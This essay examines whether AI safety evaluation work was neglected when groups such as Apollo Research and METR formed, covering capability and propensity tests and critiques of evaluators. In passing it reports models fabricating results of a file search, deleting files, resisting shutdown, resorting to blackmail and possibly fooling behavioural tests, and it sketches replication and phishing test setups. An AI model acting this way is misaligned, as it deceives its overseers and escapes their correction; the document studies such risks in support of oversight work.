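# Was AI evaluation work neglected when the 2023 wave of new organizations began?

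## What evaluation work is and what it means to call it neglected

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of what an AI model can do or tends to do. By 2022 researchers had many evaluations of ordinary qualities of language models, such as accuracy, truthfulness and bias. Very few groups tested whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, or whether it would mislead its own operators. From 2023 on, people worried about severe harm from AI founded organizations to do that testing, with Apollo Research in London among the first. Most of the new groups were third-party evaluators, meaning they tested models they had not developed. They mainly tested models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems.

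People in AI safety have since disagreed about whether this wave of new organizations filled a real gap, how long the gap lasted and whether the later groups added much. Little has been published on these questions, and much of that is in forum posts. People can easily misunderstand each other in this debate because "evaluation" covers very different kinds of test and "neglected" can mean at least four things.

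### What the tests measure

Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) defines evals as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems", which is broad enough to include a coding exam. The dispute concerns a narrower class, evaluations for extreme risks. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted that existing evaluations covered gender and racial bias, toxicity and the recitation of copyrighted text, but that very few deliberately targeted extreme risks. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed two kinds of test for these risks.

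A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it is inclined to. The best-known early example came from ARC Evals, a team led by the researcher Beth Barnes at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team tested whether a language model could replicate autonomously, which means surviving on a server, getting money and computing power, and using them to run more copies of itself. Barnes (2023) explained in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that the team connected the model to a small program that let it run commands on a server, see the results and give subtasks to new copies of itself. The researchers then gave it tasks needed for replication, such as renting a new server or writing a convincing phishing message. When a step could hurt someone, a person intervened. For example, if the model wrote an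 email to a stranger, ARC Evals sent it to one of its own researchers, who replied in the stranger's place.

Barnes gave an example of failure by text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, on a task to improve the program that gave the model its tools. The model split the task up sensibly and searched the right file. The search returned nothing, but the model summarized matches that did not exist. It also tended to delete the files on the server it was working from. Barnes judged that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) would not be enough for it to complete the task.

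A propensity evaluation, which many writers call an alignment evaluation, tests whether a model tends to behave harmfully when it is able to. A model might be able to design a new pandemic virus, for example, and yet never do so. Apollo Research's guide distinguishes capability tests, which cover what a model "can" do, from alignment tests, which cover what it "wants" to do. The simplest alignment test is to ask a model, in many different wordings, whether it would object if its developer switched it off, and to count the answers. Shevlane and colleagues used this example to show how little a simple test can establish, since a model that raises no objection in conversation might still act differently when given a real chance to keep itself running. A stronger test would stage such a chance and record what the model does.

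Both kinds depend on elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails when a tester types a single question may succeed once it has a command line, a better prompt and some training on similar tasks. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, cites research in which elicitation improved results about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A weak test can therefore give false reassurance. ARC Evals conceded on its early home page that its own evaluations were not yet robust and that it had not yet fine-tuned models to address some of their weaknesses. The number of evaluations is not enough to show whether there was a gap, because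 it also matters how hard the testers tried.

### Why one kind of test may have been more neglected than the other

In early 2023 Barnes put capability tests first because inability was the only reason to think text-davinci-003 was safe. When her team tried to get the model to do dangerous things, it failed rather than refused, so a finding about its inclinations would not have changed the conclusion that it was safe. Barnes expected inclinations to matter once models could do real damage and developers had to argue that they would not. More than a year later, in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she still described her organization's work as mostly capability evaluation, with alignment evaluations a possibility for the future.

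Propensity tests are also harder to do well. One clear success is enough to show a model has a capability. To show a model lacks a harmful tendency, testers need evidence from a wide range of settings, including some nobody has thought of, and must allow for the possibility that the model behaves well because it detects the test. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build for this reason.

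Some work already existed, though. By the end of 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had used language models to write large numbers of such tests, some of them about shutdown. Deception, which Apollo Research (2023) chose as its focus from the start, is on the border between the two kinds. Apollo's launch announcement refers to testing models for "deceptive capabilities", and a later submission to the US standards agency NIST described the organization's focus as the capability to deceive and the prerequisites for it, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. Even the terms were unsettled. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a forum post written at the start of 2024 and released as an unfinished draft, was still working out how propensity evaluations differ from capability evaluations.

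So propensity testing was probably the less developed of the two in 2023, at least for tests that could support a strong conclusion. It is less clear that this made it more neglected, because on Barnes's argument the results would not yet have mattered. But work on methods that take years to develop has to begin before anyone needs them, which is a reason to count early propensity work as valuable even if no decision in 2023 depended on it.

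### The order of events

ARC's evaluation work predates the founding wave. On 19 July 2022, Barnes advertised for contractors to probe how close models were to being able to seek power, in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*. An update on ARC's evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, kept in METR's archive, is dated 17 March 2023. Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023, the month Shevlane and colleagues published their paper. The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November. ARC Evals said in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

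METR became a separate nonprofit later than Apollo Research was founded, but its team had already worked under another name for well over a year before METR became independent.

### The framework behind the word

"Neglected" has a fairly technical meaning among the people who argue about this. It comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, a method for comparing problems that is popular in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the grantmaker that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. (Karnofsky later advised ARC Evals.) Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours adopted it. That version splits the value of one more dollar, or one more worker,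 into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their intermediate units cancel when they are multiplied. Neglectedness depends only on the resources a field already has. Another $100,000 is a 1% increase for a field with $10 million a year, but a 0.01% increase for a field with $1 billion a year, so the larger field is a hundred times less neglected.

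80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores neglectedness on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with about 10 full-time staff scores 10, one with about 100 scores 8 and one with about 1,000 scores 6. Staff numbers matter because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so those who arrive later tend to find less valuable work.

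80,000 Hours attaches several cautions to its neglectedness scale, and most of them apply to evaluation work. Neglect is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, and not because the work was premature or would not succeed. The scale also leaves out indirect effort by people who contribute to a problem while pursuing something else. In evaluation, an example would be a software company that tests its coding model for security flaws.

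The most important caution is about definitions, because a narrow problem nearly always looks more neglected than a broad one. Evaluation was a large and busy field in 2022 if it means any test of an AI model, but close to one team if it means tests for autonomous replication. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a forum post, argues that one should count the resources behind a particular solution as well as those behind the problem. On that view, evaluation could be neglected even as AI safety in general was attracting money. But anyone who uses a narrow definition to count the people working on evaluation has to use the same definition to judge its importance. Its importance then depends only on the share of AI risk that testing could help remove. Testing removes no risk by itself, and Apollo Research says in its guide that evals only inform the decisions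 of people who might make a model safer.

### Four meanings of "neglected"

The formula measures neglect only by the resources already in place. The cautions around it, and the way people use the word, bring in other ideas. The four-part division below is a reconstruction, and 80,000 Hours does not set it out in this form.

The simplest meaning of "neglected" is that the work has few staff or little money in absolute terms. This can change fast. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it is hard to call a field tiny when one organization in it can raise that much.

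A field can also have few people relative to other research areas. Judging this requires counts for those other areas too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, found nine papers on safety evaluations. Whether nine is a lot or a little depends on how much the same companies published on other safety topics and how much of their testing they wrote up in papers.

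To say that few people worked on evaluations relative to the need is another claim, because it requires some view of how much testing would be enough. Barnes argued in her 2023 talk that a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that might be catastrophic should spend at least a few percent of that on checking. For a $300 million training run, 3% would be $9 million. She also named threats that her team had no capacity to cover, such as a model that cannot act on its own but can help someone build a bioweapon, and said she would like more people to work on them.

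Finally, calling work neglected can mean that others are unlikely to take it up. This is a forecast, so counting the people already doing the work cannot settle it. 80,000 Hours recommends asking how likely someone else would be to step in. The answer determines a group's counterfactual value, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

A field can be neglected in one sense but not in another. Suppose that 20 people in the world test whether AI models can help attack water supplies. That is few in absolute terms, but the field is well staffed compared with similar ones, since only ten people test for attacks on power grids and eight for attacks on railways. Developers release five new models a year and a proper test of each takes ten person-years, so the 20 testers can cover only two of them. The field is therefore short of people relative to need.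 But the water regulator has already hired 30 more testers, who start in January, and the field will then have enough people to test all five models each year.

Whether the field is neglected depends on what the regulator does and how much work each test takes. A donor who pays for ten extra testers today gets one more model tested this year and no additional models tested in later years. If the regulator's plan fell through, the same grant would get one more model tested every year. If a model could be tested properly in four person-years, the original 20 testers would be enough to end the shortage.

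### The three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement about the founding wave is about facts, so agreeing on definitions would not resolve it. One disputed fact is how much work in 2022 and 2023 was aimed at severe harm and done with enough elicitation to be informative. Public job titles and papers are a poor guide to this, since companies may have tested their models without publishing the results.

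Another question is whether companies and governments would have done the work anyway. The answer depends on when and how well they would have done it, as well as whether they would have run tests at all. A company that would have run a similar test two years later, or kept the result private, would have filled only part of the gap.

The remaining question is when additional groups stopped adding much. The field could have been badly short of people in May 2023 and well supplied later, so it may be right both to defend the first groups and to criticize the later ones. Additional groups may also have stopped adding much at different times for capability tests and propensity tests.

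## The case that evaluation work was an unfilled gap

Beth Barnes made the fullest early case for more evaluation work in a talk in early 2023 at EA Global Bay Area, an effective altruism conference. She argued that it should be somebody's job to judge whether an AI model poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. ARC Evals was trying to take on that job.

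Barnes reasoned that if a company ever released a model that caused a disaster, the most likely explanations would be that its staff wrongly believed the model was safe, or that they knew it was risky but expected a competitor to do something dangerous anyway. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief in the first case. In the second, it would give competitors something specific to agree on, such as not training a larger model after a certain result until they had taken certain precautions. She hoped to gain about a year this way, at a point when researchers could use very capable models to work on safety. She was unsure exactly how the benefits would come about, and expected to learn within a year or so whether the approach was workable.

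### The kind of testing that was missing

Barnes said that a number of other people were testing models for dangerous properties, and she sorted their work along two axes. The first was effort, which ranged from automated benchmarks that quickly return a number to tests in which many researchers probe a model for months. The second was the question the testers asked. Some studied precursors, meaning early signs of properties that might become dangerous in later models. Others asked whether a particular model, either existing or about to exist, was itself an existential risk.

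Barnes said most other people were working on low-effort tests for precursors of dangerous capabilities. Her slide gave four examples, including BIG-bench, a large shared collection of language-model tasks, and Make-me-say, a Google DeepMind game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. ARC Evals was aiming for high-effort tests of whether a given model was dangerous now. She was describing a shortage of that kind of testing, so a long list of benchmarks would not have disproved her claim.

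One of Barnes's spare slides helps explain why she thought easy-to-run tests were inadequate. It describes a proposed persuasion test in which a participant receives $100 and the model tries to talk them into handing it over. The test is simple and produces a number, but Barnes noted that nobody knew what level would count as dangerous, and that the result was sensitive to how testers framed the task. If participants gave up $40 on average, a company would have learned very little about whether to release the model.

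ARC Evals began with a threat model, a specific account of how a model could cause a disaster. The team asked what abilities the model would need and then tested for them. It chose autonomous replication because many plausible disasters involve a stage at which the model copies itself and becomes hard to shut down. Barnes also expected this ability to appear before some more extreme ones. A model that cannot add a small feature to its own program without breaking it probably could not redesign itself into something far more capable.

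The replication test would miss other threats, such as biological misuse or a model that gradually pushed millions of users towards the same opinion. Barnes's team lacked the capacity to cover either. She said that some other people were thinking about these threats and that she wanted many groups to test for different ones.

Barnes also described trouble finding staff. In July 2022 she had advertised for three to ten contractors, at $50 an hour, to join the three or four contractors and interns she already had. She was still looking on 29 July and 9 September. At the conference she advertised six kinds of role and said that ARC Evals had not received very many applications.

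### Why one test took so much work

The test Barnes walked through in her talk shows where the labor went. One task for text-davinci-003 was to change the program that ran it so that it would be told how many tokens it had left. (Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and it can take in only a limited number at once.) The model had to find the right file on the server, understand the code, add the counter, test the new version and switch over to it.

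This was the task on which the model summarized search results that did not exist. The model had told a copy of itself to find where the code already dealt with the limit. The copy opened the empty results file, wrote that the matches looked good, and made up a summary, which was all the original had to work from. Barnes listed other failures on the same task, such as breaking code without checking it and shutting down the running program before starting the replacement.

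An automatic benchmark would have recorded a fail. Barnes's team wanted to know how close the model had come, because a slightly better model, or the same model with better tools, might pass. They corrected some of the model's mistakes and let it continue. If it then finished the task, only a small flaw had been in the way, but if it ran into five new kinds of problem, it was still far from succeeding. A program could check only some of the tasks, so people had to judge whether the model had completed the others.

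The tests on GPT-4 took similar work. As Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser, clicking links and describing pages at the model's request. Sometimes the model proposed several next steps and a person picked the best one. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 at the time, and these methods partly made up for that. The model quickly grasped the complicated setup, but it did poorly at phishing. It could list everything a phishing campaign needed, yet it would send the email before building the website the email linked to.

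Barnes conceded that such tests were expensive and depended on the testers' judgment. She was not very worried about the expense. In her slides she asked for about 1% of the cost of training, though aloud she said a "few percent". She found subjectivity the harder problem, because a company might not trust an auditor who had room to be biased. Her answer was to write detailed instructions that left testers as little discretion as possible.

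This example is good evidence that high-effort evaluation work was short of people. Anyone can run a benchmark once somebody has built it, but a test like this one needs skilled people again for each new model. Even the team that specialized in it had to test GPT-4 without fine-tuning, though Barnes considered fine-tuning really important for finding out what a model could do. *ARC Evals new report*, the group's first public report on the tests, still called them a pilot study.

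### Why developers and policymakers would need the results

Barnes was speaking to people who already worried about AI. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a related case to developers and policymakers. They argued that a model's abilities emerge during training, sometimes unexpectedly, so a company could build a model that is good at cyberattacks without intending to. Many proposed rules, including parts of the draft EU AI Act, focused on the setting in which people would use an AI system. A model with dangerous abilities could do harm even in a setting that looked low-risk, so someone would have to test the model as well.

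They then explained which decisions would depend on the results:

- **Training.** Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller or earlier models, and would delay the run if the results were worrying.
- **Release.** The results would help a developer decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. Testing would continue afterwards, because users find new ways to use a model and developers update it.
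- **Security.** A model with dangerous abilities would need stronger protection against theft, and against the model itself getting around its controls.
- **Reporting.** Regulators and other developers would get warnings that they could not easily produce for themselves.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offense to political strategy. The early testing they described covered roughly four. ARC Evals was testing for self-proliferation (the paper's term for autonomous replication), Google DeepMind was testing for manipulation, and OpenAI and its outside testers had looked at GPT-4's skill in cyberattacks and its ability to buy certain chemicals. They mentioned no similar test of political strategy or of the ability to build new AI systems. Their account was not a full survey, and companies may have had unpublished tests.

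They considered companies' own testing irreplaceable because staff know a model best and have the deepest access to it. They also wanted independent auditors who would together cover many kinds of risk, but judged this outside ecosystem "under-developed". They asked developers to give outside researchers access to models, and suggested that policymakers invest in external evaluation and make audits mandatory for highly capable systems.

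"Model evaluation for extreme risks" is more convincing on whether the tests would be useful than on how many more were needed. It notes that few evaluations dealt with extreme risks, and it cites a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it cannot show that testing was the best response or that a tenth testing group would have been as useful as a second.

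Some demand already existed. In February, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take about three months away from the grantmaker to explore direct work on AI safety. He planned to begin by helping ARC and others write safety standards based on evaluations, and he reported significant interest in such standards from some AI companies. The forecast that the tests would matter has also held up. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as having "become central" to understanding catastrophic risk from AI. However, this does not show that the work depended on the groups that joined in 2023.

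### The separate case for propensity tests

Barnes and others had argued for testing what models tend to do before she gave her talk. In a 2021 forum post, written while she was at OpenAI, she offered advice and said she would be excited to fund people to measure alignment in existing models. She defined a model as misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants even though it can give the better one and can tell which one the user wants, so a tester has to show that the model could have done better.

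Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gave an example of how to do this in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for grant proposals he wrote for Open Philanthropy with Barnes's input. He described a coding assistant that writes a correct function when the existing code looks professional, but a faulty one when it looks like a beginner's. The user wants working code in both cases, and the first case shows that the model can write it, so the faulty function is a sign of misalignment.

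Barnes argued for starting early because clear examples would help other machine-learning researchers understand the problem, and published scores might lead companies to compete on alignment. Methods developed on weak models could also help researchers detect misalignment in stronger ones. One reader objected that users want many things at once, so a model that fails on one of them may still be doing its best overall. Someone replied that the definition did assume all else was equal, but that this probably would not change many conclusions at the time. Another reader suggested measuring a model's capacity to deceive before looking for actual deception. Someone replied that the idea was useful and linked to a crude test of that kind.

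Steinhardt also addressed the objection that some dangers cannot be measured in advance. For example, a misaligned model might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control, so earlier tests would find nothing. He replied in *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI* that researchers could study similar behavior on a small scale. They could train a model on ratings from hurried crowd workers and see whether it learned to produce answers that fooled them but would not fool a careful supervisor. He expected such examples to persuade skeptical researchers more than further theoretical argument would, and thought that work on measuring and forecasting risks could absorb $10 million or more.

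By 2023 Barnes ranked propensity tests second. She wrote in her slides that they were very cheap and showed what patterns models might fall into. But she also wrote that it was somewhat unclear what to do with the results, and that the tests were not very relevant to whether a current model was dangerous, because models such as text-davinci-003 were failing at dangerous tasks, not refusing them. She said much the same about GPT-4 in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, and added that refusals would not have reassured her much, because they did not seem very robust.

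That is a convincing reason not to base a 2023 release decision on propensity tests, but a weaker reason to delay research on them. Barnes herself described an experiment that does not require a dangerous model. One team trains a model to be deceptive in its hidden reasoning while its visible reasoning looks friendly. A developer who can see only the visible reasoning then tries to train the model to be good. If the hidden reasoning is still deceptive afterwards, the developer's training method cannot be trusted. To make the experiment safer, the first team could train the model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning instead. The aim would be to find out whether alignment methods work before anyone has to rely on them, so the 2021 case for starting early still holds despite her later decision to put capabilities first.

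### Reasons to discount the case

Many of these statements came from people who were trying to hire. Barnes ended her talk with an appeal for applicants, and her slides open with a drafting note about how to explain why "ours is better" than other people's work without sounding dismissive. Her map of the field was also a pitch for her team's approach. That does not make the map wrong, but she had a reason to choose axes that placed almost no one else near her team.

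The lack of applicants is weak evidence of neglect. Barnes herself suggested the simpler explanation that ARC Evals had kept a fairly low profile, and people had told her they assumed she already had enough good candidates. The number of applicants also depends on pay, location and how widely a team advertises, and a growing organization can be short of staff even in a crowded field. At the end of 2023, *METR is hiring* advertised four positions on the same team and again encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would fit.

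The advocates were also closely connected. Barnes had contributed to Steinhardt's call for proposals, and Shevlane and colleagues thanked her for comments. Shevlane's co-authors included Paul Christiano of ARC, to whom Barnes reported, and Karnofsky advised her project. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. But some of them had little to gain from exaggerating. Steinhardt was helping to give money away, and the company employees among Shevlane's co-authors were recommending audits that would constrain their own employers.

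Money was probably not the main shortage, at least for propensity research. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project, including for work on measuring risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $463,693 over 18 months for projects on misalignment in language models led by Ethan Perez, following earlier support in October 2021. Steinhardt described room for more good projects, but a funder can have that room because too few capable people apply.

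More testing could also do harm. Barnes acknowledged in her talk that her team might draw attention to dangerous abilities or help others bring them out. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals reported that this had happened to some extent. The creator of Auto-GPT, a popular program that lets a language model pursue goals over many steps, said a description of the team's GPT-4 tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway. Barnes's general defense was that her team added little to what companies and the public were already doing with models, which is harder to accept for a large field of such teams.

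By late 2023, ARC Evals was claiming in a job advert, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that people now took it for granted that developers should test for autonomous replication, and that several leading companies were building their own evaluation teams, inspired by its work. ARC Evals was trying to attract engineers, so it had reason to overstate its influence. But if companies really were building these teams, the shortage Barnes had described was starting to shrink within a year of her talk.

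## The case that the gap was overstated or misplaced

Three arguments can be made against the claim that evaluation work was neglected in 2023. The first is that plenty of similar work already existed. This argument is reconstructed from scattered remarks, and the people who made them may not accept all of it. The second is that the missing work was not worth doing, which Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the AI policy nonprofit ControlAI, has argued at length. The third is that the real shortage was of plans for responding to a dangerous result, a point that comes from a short exchange of comments in May 2023.

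### Related work was already plentiful

By early 2023 academics had built many benchmarks, companies were red-teaming their models (attacking them to find bad behavior), and researchers had started to automate behavioral tests. According to this objection, people who called evaluation neglected were overlooking most of those doing it.

Some of the new evaluators acknowledged how much they owed to earlier work. *Ideas for the Evals Hackathon*, by Marius Hobbhahn (who leads Apollo Research), Jérémy Scheurer and Mikita Balesni, recommends papers to people new to the field. Two of them are by Ethan Perez and predate the founding wave. One is about tests written by language models, and Hobbhahn and his co-authors in effect called it one of the most influential papers in the field. In the other, one language model attacks another.

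Some people also doubted that evals were a new kind of work. *What's the deal with evals*, a forum post whose writer invited corrections, describes an eval as roughly a benchmark that is harder to score and probably meant for models with extra tools and software around them. It adds that funders seem "particularly enchanted" with evals. If evals differ so little from benchmarks, academics already building benchmarks could have covered most of the need.

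The best reply is that very few existing tests checked whether a model was dangerous when testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, says that evaluation suites were common, but that most covered general capabilities and few targeted specific risks. In most of the existing tests for dangerous capabilities, testers named a behavior they did not want and then improvised ways of getting the model to produce it. The paper describes these methods as being at an early stage. It calls for tests that strongly indicate whether a model has a dangerous capability, a standard the existing tests did not meet.

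Suppose a model scores 60% on a university chemistry exam, though it might have scored 80% with a better prompt. The score is some evidence of what the model knows. But neither this exam nor a hundred more like it would answer the developer's main question, which is whether the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, including finding ingredients and working out why a reaction had failed.

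Weak elicitation is a serious flaw because a developer may be unable to undo a decision based on it. In a forum discussion of evaluations, one commenter noted that if people later find a better way to bring out a model's abilities, a release that relied on the earlier test is very hard to reverse. Reversing it is especially hard if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Stopping a training run halfway is much easier than deleting a model that people already use.

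For propensity tests, the reply also weakens the case for new organizations. *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that observing a model's behavior is probably enough to measure its capabilities, but that measuring its alignment will probably require understanding how it works inside. If so, thousands of automatically written questions about shutdown or deception could not establish that a model was safe, even if a new group wrote thousands more. Apollo Research seems to have agreed. At its launch, it said it expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioral test, so it planned to combine such tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also said that interpretability was not yet good enough to use effectively on the most advanced models.

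The objection works against the claim that evaluation in general was neglected, but it is much weaker against Barnes's narrower claim about high-effort tests for severe harm. The people doing related work still matter to the dispute because they had skills and tools that they could have applied to dangerous capabilities, though this doesn't show that they would have done so without the new organizations.

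### A field can be small for a good reason

A low headcount shows neglect only if the work is worth doing. For example, very few people test whether language models can predict lottery numbers, but nobody thinks that work needs more staff.

Alfour argues that evaluation work should receive no further attention or investment, and that it might be right to stop it altogether. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and helped start a ControlAI campaign that warns lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complained that most AI policy organizations worry too much about looking respectable, when most politicians have never heard of the danger. He reached his conclusion about evaluation work in a later post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, after applying a similar criticism to Apollo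 Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute.

One of Alfour's reasons is that nobody has to act on evaluation results. Apollo Research had published an account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk. Its first two assumptions were that regulations would require external audits and that they would require action after a worrying result. Alfour replied that no such regulations existed. As far as he knew, no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything or caused a model to be blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

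He also argued that evaluators depend on the companies they test. A company decides whether and when an evaluator gets access to a model, and what the evaluator may reveal afterwards. Alfour wrote that insiders had told him they could not criticize the companies publicly without losing access. He quoted Barnes, who had said in an interview that she would not describe anything METR had done so far as "meaningful oversight". METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no formal authorization to alert anyone if it found a worrying result.

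If Alfour is right, the shortage of evaluators in 2023 was no reason to train more of them. On this view, campaigners for binding laws were the ones in short supply, and evaluation work made that worse by attracting staff and donors who might otherwise have joined or funded them.

But Alfour does find some tests useful. He wrote that ControlAI now tends to cite a report by Palisade, another research group, on models that resist being shut down, and Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail. Both results come from tests of what models tend to do. One commenter who largely agreed with him said that the money given to METR and Apollo Research would have done more good at Palisade or somewhere similar. This part of the criticism is about which tests people run and who hears about them, so it could be true even if there was a shortage of propensity tests that the public can understand.

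Several commenters replied that laws depend on evaluators already being in place. A legislature will struggle to require a safety test that nobody knows how to run. As one commenter noted, it could create a powerful agency and leave the details for later, but that takes more political will and the agency might achieve little. Another commenter argued that if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make companies work with them. Evaluation groups that had no power in 2023 could therefore still have been preparing for a time when they would have it.

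Later events give this reply some support. Commenters listed laws that had since passed, including the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and one pointed out that the code of practice under the EU law calls for external evaluations. Alfour's statement that there were no such regulations was too strong by 2026, though it would have been roughly true when Apollo Research began. One commenter believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed, but gave no example.

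A case from June 2026 comes close to contradicting the claim that no company has ever had to act. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get permission before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both in response. The government was worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. It said a trusted partner had found a way to do so with Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), and CNN identified the partner as Amazon.

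A government forced a company to restrict its models because of something an outsider had found. But the outsider was a large technology company, and the government used export controls, so it didn't need a law on AI testing. The case shows that outside tests can have consequences, but gives little support to the view that those consequences required the specialist groups founded from 2023.

Evaluators can also influence people other than the companies they test. In another forum discussion, a critic wrote that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench, which measure skill at hacking and at AI research, could not inform anyone's decisions. Someone replied that companies were not the main audience for such results. The results still have to change somebody's mind to be useful, and they might change it in the wrong direction. A commenter on Alfour's post worried that telling people a model cannot yet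 cause a catastrophe makes them complacent. That worry could apply to much of the work in 2023, since the models that Barnes's team tested mostly failed. But the commenter admitted that it was not a solid basis for choosing what to tell people.

The reply about future laws is a reasonable defense of having some evaluators in 2023, but a weaker defense of having many, because a few competent groups may be enough to show lawmakers that testing is possible. Alfour's criticism would be more damaging if he could show that evaluation groups had made laws less likely to pass. He suggested that depending on companies sometimes gives these groups a reason to oppose regulation, but as one commenter complained, he did not explain how this had affected any particular law.

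### Who would act on a dangerous result

When Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023, a commenter named Akash asked what would happen after a dangerous-capability evaluation "goes off". He had the impression that few people were working on this and thought sharp newcomers could make real progress. Someone agreed that the question felt neglected and mentioned forthcoming work by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Another reader said that a positive result from a deception test has to be convincing but also has to come early enough for people to react.

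Suppose an evaluator finds on a Friday that a model can break into a water company's control systems. The evaluator has signed a nondisclosure agreement, so it can tell only the developer. The developer has no rule for handling such a finding and plans to release the model on Monday. No official is responsible for warning water companies. A second evaluator could confirm the finding over the weekend, but someone who had already written a response plan would be far more useful.

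The best reply is that a plan for responding needs a test to trigger it, and that the early evaluators were working on both. The agreements Barnes hoped for between companies already tied test results to safety measures. In *What I would do if I wasn’t at ARC Evals*, Lawrence Chan (2023) described his job at ARC Evals as working on safety standards for AI companies. By February 2025, METR had a policy team that worked on the thresholds at which companies should strengthen their security. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its director, Painter (2025), described how companies were using such thresholds as conditional red lines. A donor who paid for evaluation work at METR was therefore also paying for some work on how to respond to the results.

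Other researchers took up the question fairly quickly. *Deployment Corrections*, published in October 2023, recommended that developers prepare for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It borrowed a four-part process from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the correction, and recovery. It warned that a discovery might come long after release, when other companies had already built the model into their products.

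Later work dealt more with governments. In July 2024, researchers who had studied the US government's ability to respond to AI threats recommended that an agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* noted that companies were already running evaluations, but that it was still unclear what should happen when an evaluation found a capability that attackers could use. It proposed a system to pass such results to the people best placed to respond, so that they had time to prepare. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly said that US policy emphasized detecting risks through evaluations and needed matching work on preparedness.

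The subject kept growing in 2025. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) considered how to respond if people lose control of an AI system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggested that developers announce how they will test their models, which results would trigger a stronger response and what security measures would follow, and then repeat the tests at set intervals. This is close to what Barnes proposed in early 2023, but presented as part of emergency planning.

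Governments have done less. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, says that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The events of June 2026 fit this description. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after nearly three weeks. In a letter that day, reported by Ghaffary and Eastland, the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

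Akash's comment was one person's impression, and neither he nor the person who agreed with him counted the people working on responses. But the later literature suggests that they were right, since specialists were still calling the question unanswered after companies had made evaluations routine. This means that each additional test was worth less than it would have been if someone had been ready to act on the result, though it doesn't mean that too many people were doing evaluations in 2023.

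### Whether other safety work was shorter of people

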